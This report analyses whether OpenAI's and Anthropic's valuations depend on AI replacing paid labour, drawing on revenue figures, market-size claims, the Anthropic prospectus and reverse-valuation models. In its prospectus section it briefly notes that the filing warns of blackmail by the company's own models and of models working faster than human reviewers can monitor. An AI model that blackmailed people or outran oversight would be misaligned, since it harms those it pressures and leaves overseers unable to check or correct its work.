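# Whether Frontier AI Developers' Growth Depends on Replacing Labour Across the Economy

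## What the claim says and how AI developers earn money

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general AI models, which can write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known independent developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind does similar work, but it is part of Google, whose accounts combine AI income with that of a much larger business, so arguments about what a frontier developer is worth mostly concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors value both at many times their yearly sales. A common explanation is that investors expect AI to do a large part of the work people are now paid to do, and expect the developers to receive some of what employers save.

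That explanation may be right, but it combines several claims that need different evidence. The sales figures that people cite for it are also easy to misread.

### Where the income comes from

The basic product is access to a model. Individuals pay a monthly subscription, and companies buy a seat for each employee who will use the model. When a business builds the model into its own software, its programs send text to the model and the developer charges by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, groups all of this into one category, which this report calls access sales. The category includes coding assistants when customers pay for them in these ways. In February 2026 OpenAI counted over 50 million individual subscribers, and another 9 million people used its models through paid business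 accounts, according to company figures that Peterson cites. In early December it announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

Advertising lets a developer earn money from users who pay nothing. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertising pilot had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. By December, advertising was earning money at a rate of about $3 billion a year, roughly 6% of OpenAI's total revenue by Huxiu's figures.

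A developer can also charge for a finished result instead of for use of the model. In drug discovery, for example, it might collect a payment when a compound passes an agreed milestone, then a royalty on sales if the drug reaches the market. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief proposed licensing, intellectual-property agreements and outcome pricing for scientific work. How much a developer receives depends on the contract. Peterson describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments, the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in an automated laboratory, and the partners reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product that came out of the work. The partners have not published terms showing whether OpenAI receives any of the revenue from those sales.

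Finally, a developer can own part of a business that uses AI. OpenAI announced a stake in Thrive Holdings, an owner of service businesses, in December 2025, and majority control of a separate venture, the OpenAI Deployment Company, in May 2026. A minority stake gives the developer a share of whatever the firm distributes, or a gain if the developer sells the stake for a profit, but it does not add the firm's sales to the developer's revenue. Even with majority control, outside investors may have to be paid first.

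Some spending on services is harder to classify. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will build AI systems alongside customers. Peterson presumes that the company hopes to recover part of that money by having customers spend more on access.

### How large the sales are

Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its amended prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI, which is still private, ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about a fifth below what the company had hoped for, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

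The $17 billion is revenue that Anthropic recorded over a quarter, whereas annualised revenue, or the run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often by multiplying one month's figure by 12. OpenAI's version, as Landymore describes it, combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of metered use. A run rate assumes that customers will keep using the models as they have recently. Multiplying Anthropic's quarterly revenue by four gives $68 billion, a cruder run rate but one based on a filed figure. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which makes OpenAI's about $10 billion.

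Even that comparison is not like for like, because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. These partners are hyperscalers, very large operators of data centres such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell the models to their own customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Both treatments comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

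This difference explains why OpenAI's reported run rate dropped from $70 billion to $50 billion in the autumn of 2026 without any fall in sales. The higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. Sources disagree about which sales OpenAI leaves out. According to a Reuters story, published by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, OpenAI excludes all sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, but according to Mills it records a share of some of them.

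Reuters calculated that Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of the sales they handle. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share and handled all its sales, restating $50 billion on Anthropic's method would give just under $60 billion. So either OpenAI's partners keep much more than 16%, or OpenAI omits some of these sales entirely. The method also affects how Anthropic compares with OpenAI. Deducting a 16% fee from half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would reduce the total to about $15.6 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI, while excluding partner sales completely would reduce it to around $9 billion, slightly behind.

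### From sales to a share price

The price of a whole company is its market capitalisation, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore, or about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. For a private company like OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is the valuation investors agreed in the latest funding round, which was $852 billion in March 2026. Such valuations can overstate what a company is worth because they apply the price of the new investors' shares to every share, and those investors often receive preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack.

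Shareholders ultimately want cash, and revenue is a poor guide to it. Free cash flow is the revenue left after operating costs, taxes, investment and working-capital needs (the money tied up in day-to-day trading). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, after its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash and it spent $482 million on equipment and other capital. Over the same six months the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of which was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares). The free cash flow figure is not a safe guide to later years, because Anthropic has signed contracts for computing capacity that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

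Most of the cash that would justify today's prices lies years ahead, so investors discount it for the wait and the risk. The yearly rate at which they do this is called the discount rate. At 10% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 now; at 15%, it is worth about $25. An analyst can value a company by forecasting its cash flows and discounting them. Reverse valuation starts with the price and solves for the future revenue that would justify it. Peterson calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together would need annual revenue of between $733 billion and $2.79 trillion by the tenth year, depending on the assumptions.

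Total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible sale in its market. Some estimates of this figure for AI reach $30 trillion, but they are upper limits on revenue, not forecasts of what any company will earn.

### Three claims in one

The claim that AI companies need to replace workers may mean that the developers intend to sell replacements for workers. Evidence for this intention comes from what executives tell investors and what the companies choose to build. Whether workers are actually replaced is a separate question, because a developer could fail to carry out its plan, and customers could cut staff even if the developer never intended it.

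The speaker may instead mean that replacing workers would be enough to justify the valuations. Wages are a very large sum, but developers' earnings also depend on the capture share, which is the fraction of the value of AI's work that goes to the model's developer rather than to customers, consumers and other suppliers. Competition can make that fraction small. Some rivals publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. If several models can do the same work, customers can push the price down towards the cost of running them. AI could then replace many workers while its developers earned relatively little.

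The strongest version of the claim is that only replacing labour could earn developers enough to justify their valuations. Testing it means adding up what they could earn from subscriptions that people buy for their own use, advertising, royalties on new drugs, and tools that make workers more productive without replacing them, which economists call augmentation. The size of the world's wage bill is irrelevant to this claim. A large wage bill might show that replacing labour could earn enough, but not whether other sources could too.

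Peterson finds that access sales alone could support the prices under demanding assumptions. This does not answer the strongest claim, because the categories sort income by how the customer pays. They don't show whether the customer is using AI for labour substitution, meaning work that an employer would otherwise have paid people to do. A customer paying for metered use might produce a report that an analyst would have written, or one that nobody would have commissioned at the old price.

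The word "justify" is also imprecise. A company can grow quickly for years and still disappoint investors who paid too much for its shares, so its growth may not depend on replacing labour even where its share price does. And a share price can partly reflect an outcome that investors think unlikely. Suppose a developer would be worth $5 trillion if AI replaced labour widely and $500 billion if it did not, and investors gave the first outcome a 20% chance. They would pay about $1.4 trillion for the developer, and $1 trillion of that would come from the outcome they thought unlikely.

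### How much replacement, and of what

Deep changes in one occupation could support AI developers' sales on something like today's scale while most other occupations stayed as they were. Programming is the usual example, since coding tools are among the developers' most successful products. A hypothetical field that employs two million people at $150,000 each would have a wage bill of $300 billion a year. If AI did half the work and developers captured a fifth of its value, they would earn $30 billion a year from that field. The figures from reverse valuation are many times larger, so reaching them might depend on replacing labour across the economy.

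Losing a task is also different from losing a job. A paralegal may review documents, prepare filings and talk to clients. If AI takes over the document review, the paralegal may spend more time on the other tasks, and the job changes but survives. Or four paralegals may now be able to do the work of five, in which case the firm can cut a position without dismissing anyone by not replacing the next paralegal who leaves. Counting the tasks that AI can do therefore does not show how many jobs are lost.

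Suppose a law firm pays a developer $1,000 for AI that does work worth $10,000 in staff hours. The developer's capture share is 10%, and the other $9,000 of value goes to someone else. The firm might cut $10,000 from its payroll and keep the difference. It might instead keep all its staff and use the freed hours for more cases, or charge its clients less. The developer receives $1,000 in each case, so an outsider couldn't tell from its accounts which of these the firm had done. The outsider would need to see the firm's payroll, hiring and fees.

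Even those records might not show whether AI has replaced labour. If the firm takes more cases with the same staff, the answer depends on what it would have done without AI. If it would have hired another lawyer for the extra cases, it has substituted AI for a person even though nobody lost a job, but not if it would have turned the cases away.

The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, does not clearly distinguish these possibilities either. Suppose the firm has an income of $100,000 and spends $60,000 of it on wages, leaving other costs aside. If it cuts wages by $10,000, labour's share of its income falls from 60% to 50%. If it instead keeps all its workers at the same pay and earns $10,000 more from new cases, the share still falls, to about 55%.

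How a developer charges can affect what it earns. A customer with 100 seats at $240 a year, the price Peterson uses as a benchmark, pays $24,000. If the customer then replaces 30 of those seat holders with AI, it pays $16,800, and the developer earns less unless it has raised the seat price or also sells the customer metered use.

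## What developers and investors say the market is

Software companies usually estimate their market from what customers already spend on software. Some AI developers and their investors instead use what employers spend on labour. This is fairly direct evidence that they hope to sell AI that does whole jobs. It is weaker evidence that they need to, because a company can include wages in its market estimate without depending on them, and the people preparing these estimates are usually trying to raise money.

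### From software budgets to wages

OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of its principles, defined the artificial general intelligence it aimed to build as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and promised to try to make such systems benefit everyone. These systems could take over people's work rather than just help with it, but the definition doesn't specify how they would be used. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time and did not sell access to a model until 2020, so although the charter is good evidence of what its founders wanted to build, it is poor evidence of where they expected revenue to come from.

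Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, argued in *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024) that AI companies turn labour into software, so their market is services, which is much larger than the market for software. Their example was Sierra, a startup that charges for each customer-service problem its AI resolves. Charging for each employee who uses the software would make little sense, because the AI resolves these problems without one.

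The startup Mechanize took this reasoning to its extreme. Three former researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, founded it in 2025 to build simulated workplaces in which developers could train models to do office jobs. They described their aim as automating the whole economy, and they used total wages to estimate the size of their potential market, at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide.

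Those figures are roughly right if "wages" means all income from work. American employers paid about $15 trillion in wages and benefits in 2024, according to the national accounts, so Mechanize's $18 trillion probably includes some self-employment income. The International Labour Organization estimated that workers received a little over 52% of world income in 2024. In a world economy of about $110 trillion, that share is $58 trillion.

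Treating total wages as the size of the market is harder to defend, because much of the $60 trillion pays for nursing, building, cooking and other physical work that a language model cannot do without a robot. Mechanize sells training environments to AI developers, so it gains if they believe the market is this large.

### The $30 trillion estimate

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. Anthropic had not published this figure. *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, The Next Web's summary of the report, said the company based the figure on the full scope of work that AI models could complete.

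Anthropic's reported market is too large to have come from adding up software budgets. The research firm Gartner forecast in late 2025 that the world would spend about $6 trillion on information technology in 2026, including phones, data centres and telephone service. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the year before the report, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's reported market.

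The nearest precedent came a few months earlier, when SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, estimated its market at $28.5 trillion in the filing for its June 2026 share offering. It called this the largest "actionable" market in human history. AI accounted for $26.5 trillion of the total, and rockets and satellites for the rest. The gap between the two companies' AI estimates is therefore at least $3.5 trillion.

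Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, noted that the $30 trillion is more than China's output, about the same as that of the United States, and a quarter of the world's $120 trillion. The comparison with the United States, which critics like to quote, is a little misleading. All American workers together earn only $18 trillion by Mechanize's count, so an estimate based on work has to cover other countries or include something besides pay. The $30 trillion is about half of the world's labour income. Neither The Next Web nor Nolan breaks the figure down by occupation or country, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's bankers left out manual work or counted all work and then applied a discount.

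A company can count work as part of its market without expecting to eliminate the jobs of the people who do it. For example, the seller of a tool that made every accountant a fifth more productive could reasonably include accountants' pay in its market. It was Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, who interpreted the market as replacement. He told Nolan that Claude arguably does some coding work from beginning to end, so its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Brunicki was explaining how a company could justify such a figure, not describing Anthropic's plans. He doubted that Anthropic could keep a large share of that market once customers had cheaper models built on open-source systems and specialised for their industries.

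The full wage bill is also more than even a monopolist could expect to collect, because an employer has little reason to switch to AI that costs as much as the worker it would replace. If AI did all $30 trillion worth of work at a fifth of the wage, all developers combined would collect only $6 trillion. Lower prices might lead customers to order more work, which would recover some of the difference.

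### Anthropic's prospectus on markets and jobs

A figure in a prospectus deserves more weight than one in a leak, because people who buy shares in a US public offering can sue the company over material statements in the prospectus that are false or misleading. The risk of being sued has less effect on market estimates than on last year's sales figures, since a theoretical maximum is hard to prove false, but it gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask where the estimate came from.

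Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. That day, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) put the market estimate at $40 trillion, compared with "more than" $30 trillion in the August leak to the *Journal*. The two figures can be reconciled, because "more than" set no upper limit and the *Journal*'s sources had warned that the plans could change. But if both figures measure the same thing, the estimate grew in two months by about four times the yearly revenue of the listed American technology sector. The economy did not change by that much between August and October, so the increase more likely reflects a different choice about what to count.

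Forty trillion dollars is a third of the world's output and about two thirds of its labour income by Mechanize's count. A total that large very likely includes a great deal of paid work, but it doesn't show how much would come from work that AI takes over, work that it speeds up, or products that nobody sells today.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that Anthropic lists job displacement among the risks as a possible cost to the company, but does not count the cost to the people displaced. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills, though it acknowledges that human oversight can fail when firms are pushing for productivity.

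The warning about jobs is a risk disclosure rather than a forecast. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves, since a shareholder who was warned has a weaker case in court. Anthropic's list is exceptionally long, at about 30% of a 240,000-word filing. Meta's ran to 15,600 words, according to a chart published with Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic also warns about human extinction, blackmail by its own models and the possibility that its warnings "may be used against us in litigation", so a mention of unemployment is to be expected. The entry shows that Anthropic's lawyers considered displacement a plausible source of trouble for the company, but not how much revenue depends on it.

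Another risk that Mills picked out relates more directly to the product. Anthropic warns that its models may do autonomous work faster than human reviewers can monitor it. That warning makes more sense for a company that expects its customers to hand over long stretches of work and look mainly at the results than for one selling a writing aid. Checking the work still costs money, as Chakravorti points out, and a customer that ignores this cost will overestimate what AI has saved. If a firm replaces ten analysts but needs three people to review the output, it saves seven salaries at most.

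In the prospectus, Anthropic describes at least one way it depends on automation, but this concerns its own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. That would make its growth depend on replacing labour in one small occupation, AI research, where Anthropic is itself the employer. It does not follow that accountants or lawyers must also lose their work, because Anthropic could sell better models as assistants or as replacements, and it would need to keep up with rivals either way.

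Anthropic's formal purpose is little help in judging whether its growth depends on replacing labour. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh other interests alongside shareholders' financial ones. Its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and, unlike OpenAI's charter, does not mention work. The directors must also consider people whom the company's conduct materially affects. That group could plausibly include displaced workers, but the duty to balance their interests would not commit the company to protecting their jobs.

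### The argument that replacement is necessary

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known person to argue that AI companies have no alternative to replacing workers. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. In autumn 2025, he told Bloomberg that he did not believe the industry's investments could pay off without replacing human labour. He thought the large companies were betting on mass replacement because that was where the most money would be.

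These are two separate claims. To support the first, Hinton would have had to add up the developers' other possible sources of income and show that the total falls short, which he did not do. The second is about what executives expect, and the market estimates that followed in 2026 fit it well. Hinton is an expert on how neural networks learn, so his opinion carries weight on what AI may be able to do, but much less on what a company can charge for it.

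On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in September 2025, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety, predicted unemployment of up to 99%. He argued that employers won't hire a person for most jobs when a $20 subscription or a free model does the same work.

If Yampolskiy is right about the price, his scenario supports the fear of job loss but weakens the idea that job loss would make developers rich, so it is a bad argument for their valuations. An employer who replaces a $60,000 worker with a $20 monthly subscription pays $240 a year and saves 99.6% of the wage. At that price, replacing a hundred million workers would bring in $24 billion a year, less than half of OpenAI's present run rate, and a free model would bring in nothing.

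### When developers promise to assist workers

Developers also describe their products as help for people who keep their jobs. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of how well models perform tasks taken from 44 occupations. OpenAI used the test to show how close its models had come to professional work, but also to explain why professionals would still be needed. It wrote that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down, and that AI could take over the routine ones and leave people more time for creative work and judgement.

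Companies can sincerely say both that AI will assist workers and that its market is the wages those workers are paid, if the two statements refer to different times. They also have reasons to emphasise assistance when speaking to employees and legislators, and wages when speaking to investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguished the two periods in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, he wrote, the remaining 10% makes the human worker more productive and raises pay. In the long run he expected AI to become so capable and so cheap that this would stop being true. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

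Anthropic's economists have since set out conditions for both outcomes in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the American economy in 2030. The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI automates some tasks, assists with others, leaves the rest alone and creates some new ones. Users enter how capable they expect AI to become and how widely they expect firms to use it. In scenarios where growth rises to as much as twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise, depending on the industry. In scenarios where growth is faster than any in history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer, although society as a whole becomes far richer.

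Anthropic has told the public that AI could add a great deal to the economy without mass unemployment. This casts some doubt on Hinton's claim, since a doubling of growth would create a lot of income. But the scenarios describe the economy and don't project Anthropic's finances. In the milder ones, a developer might earn too little to satisfy its shareholders, even if workers and customers did well.

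### A market estimate as a sales pitch

Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter called *The High-Tech Strategist*, dismissed the $30 trillion figure. Nolan reported that Hickey compared it with American output of $32.5 trillion and called it nonsense that helps Wall Street and Silicon Valley take money from unwitting investors before a crash. The comparison would be a strong objection if Anthropic had forecast $30 trillion in sales, but it is weaker against a theoretical ceiling, particularly one that covers the whole world. Hickey may be right about the motive, but the size of the figure doesn't prove it. Executives can believe in an enormous market and also know that talking about it helps sell shares.

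Before SpaceX's offering, Aswath Damodaran, a professor of finance at New York University, told the *Journal* that the AI portion of the company's market estimate, $26.5 trillion, was "reaching the end of what's plausible and pushing beyond". His objection applies more strongly to an estimate of $30 trillion or $40 trillion.

*The Big Market Delusion*, an earlier paper by Damodaran and Bradford Cornell, describes more generally how investors as a group can overpay for companies pursuing one very large market, even if the market is real and some of the companies succeed. Founders and their backers tend to be overconfident, and investors judge each company on its own story. Each company's price may look reasonable given a modest share of the market, but together the prices can imply more revenue than the whole market will produce. Investors could make this mistake with SpaceX's and Anthropic's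 estimates, which presumably cover much of the same work. For example, an employer that pays Anthropic to handle its invoices will not also pay SpaceX to handle them.

Uber shows how far later sales can fall below a market estimate. When the ride-hailing company went public in 2019, it claimed a market of $6 trillion, based on the value of all the miles people travel by car and public transport worldwide. Some analysts called that aggressive. In 2024, customers spent about $163 billion through Uber's apps, including on food delivery and freight, or under 3% of the estimate. Uber recorded about $44 billion of that spending as revenue, equal to 0.7% of the estimate, and most of the rest went to drivers, couriers and restaurants.

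Most of the miles that Uber counted in its market were never available to it, because people already owned cars and kept driving themselves. Much paid work may likewise be unavailable to AI developers, if employers keep people on for reasons that have little to do with whether AI can perform the task. Uber also had to share the fare on the trips it did win. A developer similarly has to share revenue when it sells through a cloud provider, or through a software company that builds its own product on the model.

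Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023 on a tiny fraction of the $6 trillion market it had described. The office-rental company WeWork claimed a $3 trillion market in the share offering it abandoned in 2019, eventually listed through a merger, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. An investor who compared only the two market estimates would have learned almost nothing about which company would survive.

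Such an estimate shows what business a company wants investors to picture. The Next Web notes that it also helps justify spending on data centres and guides decisions about which products to build. A company that defines its market as work has reason to invest in models that can finish a task unaided, even if most of its customers currently want an assistant. That reason is much the same whether the total is $30 trillion or $40 trillion.

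Brunicki expected professional investors to read Anthropic's number as a kind of mission statement, while individuals buying a few shares might take it more literally. He told Nolan that the professionals would build their own cash-flow models from the company's existing markets, contracts and planned products, looking about five years ahead. Anthropic itself reportedly used forecasts that put its 2028 revenue at $190 billion to $200 billion, about three times its annualised third-quarter sales and less than 1% of a $30 trillion market.

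## How much revenue the valuations require, and how much work that represents

Even if Anthropic meets that forecast of $200 billion in revenue in 2028, it will be well short of the revenue its valuation requires. Peterson's October 2026 reverse valuation of OpenAI and Anthropic shows roughly how large the gap is, though it does not settle whether investors were right to pay those prices.

### From a price to a revenue figure

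Peterson takes two figures for each company from observation, its valuation and its recent sales, and assumes the rest. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, when it was taking in about $2 billion a month, so Peterson starts its revenue at $24 billion a year. Anthropic (2026) announced a valuation of $965 billion in May, along with a run rate above $47 billion, and Peterson uses that run rate as the company's starting revenue.

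The equation sets the price equal to all the cash the business will ever produce, marked down for the wait:

λP = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰]

P is the price, and the sum (Σ) runs over the next ten years. In year t the company has revenue Rₜ and keeps a fraction mₜ of it, the cash margin, as free cash flow. Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ converts that cash to its value today at a discount rate of r. The last term is today's value of all cash flow after year ten, if it grows at a steady rate g for ever.

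The multipliers λ and q both equal 1 in the main calculation. If λ is below 1, the business has to justify only part of the price, which makes sense if the rest reflects cash in the bank or the protections attached to preferred shares. Setting q below 1 gives less weight to the distant years. Revenue grows by the same percentage each year, so the starting level and the year-ten figure, R₁₀, determine revenue in every year between. The analyst tries different values of R₁₀ until the two sides match.

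Peterson's reference case assumes a 15% discount rate, a cash margin that rises in a straight line from −10% to 25%, and 2% growth after year ten. Under these assumptions, OpenAI needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, which means growing by 49% a year. In year five, it would have revenue of about $178 billion and a margin of 7.5%, producing $13 billion in cash, worth less than $7 billion today. In year ten, it would produce $330 billion in cash, worth about $82 billion today.

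The first ten years account for only about $211 billion of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The other three quarters comes from later years, when OpenAI must keep earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year indefinitely. The split is almost the same for Anthropic, whose revenue must grow 41% a year and reach $1.47 trillion in year ten. Together, the two companies need $2.79 trillion in revenue in year ten.

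Peterson also calculates a more optimistic case, with a discount rate of 10% and a margin that reaches 40%. The combined revenue requirement drops to $733 billion, roughly what Walmart sells in a year. OpenAI would need $347 billion of that and Anthropic $386 billion, so they would have to grow by 31% and 23% a year respectively.

### Why the two answers are so far apart

The reference requirement is nearly four times the optimistic one, although both start from the same prices and sales. The table shows how much each assumption contributes. Each row changes one assumption in the reference case, except for one row that combines two changes.

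| Assumption changed | Combined revenue needed in year ten |
|---|---|
| None (15% discount rate, 25% cash margin) | $2.79 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $1.21 trillion |
| Cash margin of 40% | $1.68 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% and cash margin of 40% | $0.73 trillion |
| Cash margin of 15% | $4.85 trillion |
| Half as much credit for the years after year ten | $4.56 trillion |
| No growth after year ten | $3.16 trillion |
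| Business supports three quarters of the price | $2.07 trillion |

The discount rate matters more than the margin because so much of the value lies far in the future. Each dollar of cash flow in year ten implies later cash flows worth about $1.94 today at a 15% discount rate, or $4.92 at 10%. A rate of about 10% is normal for an established company, and investors usually ask for more from a young one whose market could disappear. The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore much easier to justify if the companies are nearly as safe as Microsoft than if a rival could overtake them in three years.

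The margin is easier to compare with real companies, and Peterson uses two as benchmarks. ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after buying property and equipment. The figure for Accenture, a consulting firm, was 15.6%. A margin of 40% is therefore higher than a successful software company achieves, and 25% is between software and consulting. Deducting the cost of paying staff in shares as well lowers the two companies' figures to 19.7% and 12.6%.

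This affects the labour question because a developer that sold completed work would be in a business more like Accenture's. It might win a larger share of customers' spending but keep less of each dollar. At a 15% margin, the two companies would need $4.85 trillion in revenue. The comparison is imperfect because most of Accenture's costs are salaries, while a developer's would be mostly computing.

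Current sales hardly affect the revenue required. Doubling both starting figures lowers the reference requirement by only 2 or 3%, so the growth in sales since the spring has brought the target closer but barely lowered it. Early losses matter more. On the reference path, OpenAI has a small cash surplus totalling $14.6 billion over its first five years, but according to a *Financial Times* report that Peterson cites, OpenAI has privately projected a deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Including those losses raises its year-ten requirement from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion, or from $347 billion to $443 billion on the optimistic terms.

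Anthropic's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.45 billion, about 21% of its revenue, whereas Peterson assumes that the company starts by losing cash. But six months of results are little evidence of whether it can keep a quarter of its revenue as free cash flow for decades while paying for new models.

### The requirement at more recent prices

The spring valuations are now out of date. Peterson repeats the calculation for higher valuations, of which $2 trillion is the closest to Anthropic's recent market capitalisation. At that valuation, Anthropic alone would need $3.12 trillion of revenue in year ten on the reference terms, or $820 billion on the optimistic terms. With OpenAI valued at $1.43 trillion, the price under discussion in its latest funding talks, the two companies together would need $5.37 trillion or $1.41 trillion respectively.

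Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2028, $195 billion, is above the path in Peterson's model, even at the $2 trillion price. But to reach $3.12 trillion by 2036, Anthropic's revenue would still have to grow by about 41% a year for another eight years. Reaching $820 billion would require growth of about 20% a year, which large technology companies have sometimes sustained for that long.

All of these figures describe a single path that investors treat as certain. If investors saw an even chance that the company would end up worthless, it would have to be worth twice the price on the successful path, and its revenue there would be roughly twice as high. The 15% discount rate in the reference figures already allows for some of that risk, so doubling them would count that part twice. Doubling the optimistic figures is more reasonable, and brings them much of the way to the reference case.

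### How large a share of customers' spending this is

Peterson next asks how much customers would have to spend on AI for OpenAI and Anthropic to take in this much. The companies that make the models will receive a fraction of what people and businesses spend in 2036 on AI software and services, including work that AI completes for them. OpenAI and Anthropic will receive a fraction of that. If half of all spending reached model makers and these two received 60% of that half, their joint share would be 30%.

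Nobody knows how large the total will be, so Peterson tries three. At the spring prices, the two companies would need the following shares:

| Customer spending on AI in 2036 | Share needed, reference case | Share needed, optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

The reference case is impossible if spending reaches only $2 trillion, because the companies would need more than 100% of it. At the higher valuations of $2 trillion and $1.43 trillion, it is impossible even if spending reaches $5 trillion, because they would need 107%. The optimistic case is possible at all three spending totals, though a 36.6% share would be remarkable in a market that includes Google, Microsoft and open-weight models.

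Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $1.04 trillion on AI software and services in 2026. Its categories differ from Peterson's and may count some transactions between businesses, but from that base, reaching $5 trillion would require growth of 17% a year, and reaching $10 trillion would require 25%. The world now spends roughly $6 trillion on information technology of every kind, so customers would have to find much of the $10 trillion outside their present technology budgets. They could take it from wages, which are by far the largest cost in most office work, or from the income from higher sales.

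### What the data centres need to earn

The hyperscalers also have a revenue target, set by their spending on data centres. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates it by discounting future cash, as Peterson does, but starts from the cost of the investment instead of a share price. Bernstein and Cummings are Stanford economists who have argued since 2025 that AI is a financial bubble.

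By Bernstein and Cummings's count, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and received $277 billion in AI revenue. To break even on that spending, the six companies would need another $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years. To earn the return they get on their existing businesses, they would need $3.8 trillion. Bernstein and Cummings expect the companies to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which raises the revenue required to between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower figure is about equal to the six companies' total revenue over the past ten years.

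Much of the difficulty is that the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Technology companies expect an AI chip to earn money for five or six years, so revenue that arrives in the ninth year is too late to pay for it. Customers tend to take longer than that to adopt new technology. Bernstein and Cummings point out that only 5% of mechanical power was electric in 1900, and that it took another 30 years to reach 80%. Electricity made factories much more productive only after their owners rearranged them. An employer that wants to replace staff with AI also has to reorganise the work first, so replacing labour would not necessarily bring in money any sooner than helping workers would.

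They calculate that the six companies would need between $520 billion and $850 billion in AI revenue next year, about three to four and a half times this year's revenue of about $180 billion. That multiple applies to the first year. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reported that revenue would have to triple or quadruple every year for a decade. That can't be right, because tripling $180 billion ten times would give more than $10 quadrillion, almost 90 times the output of the world economy.

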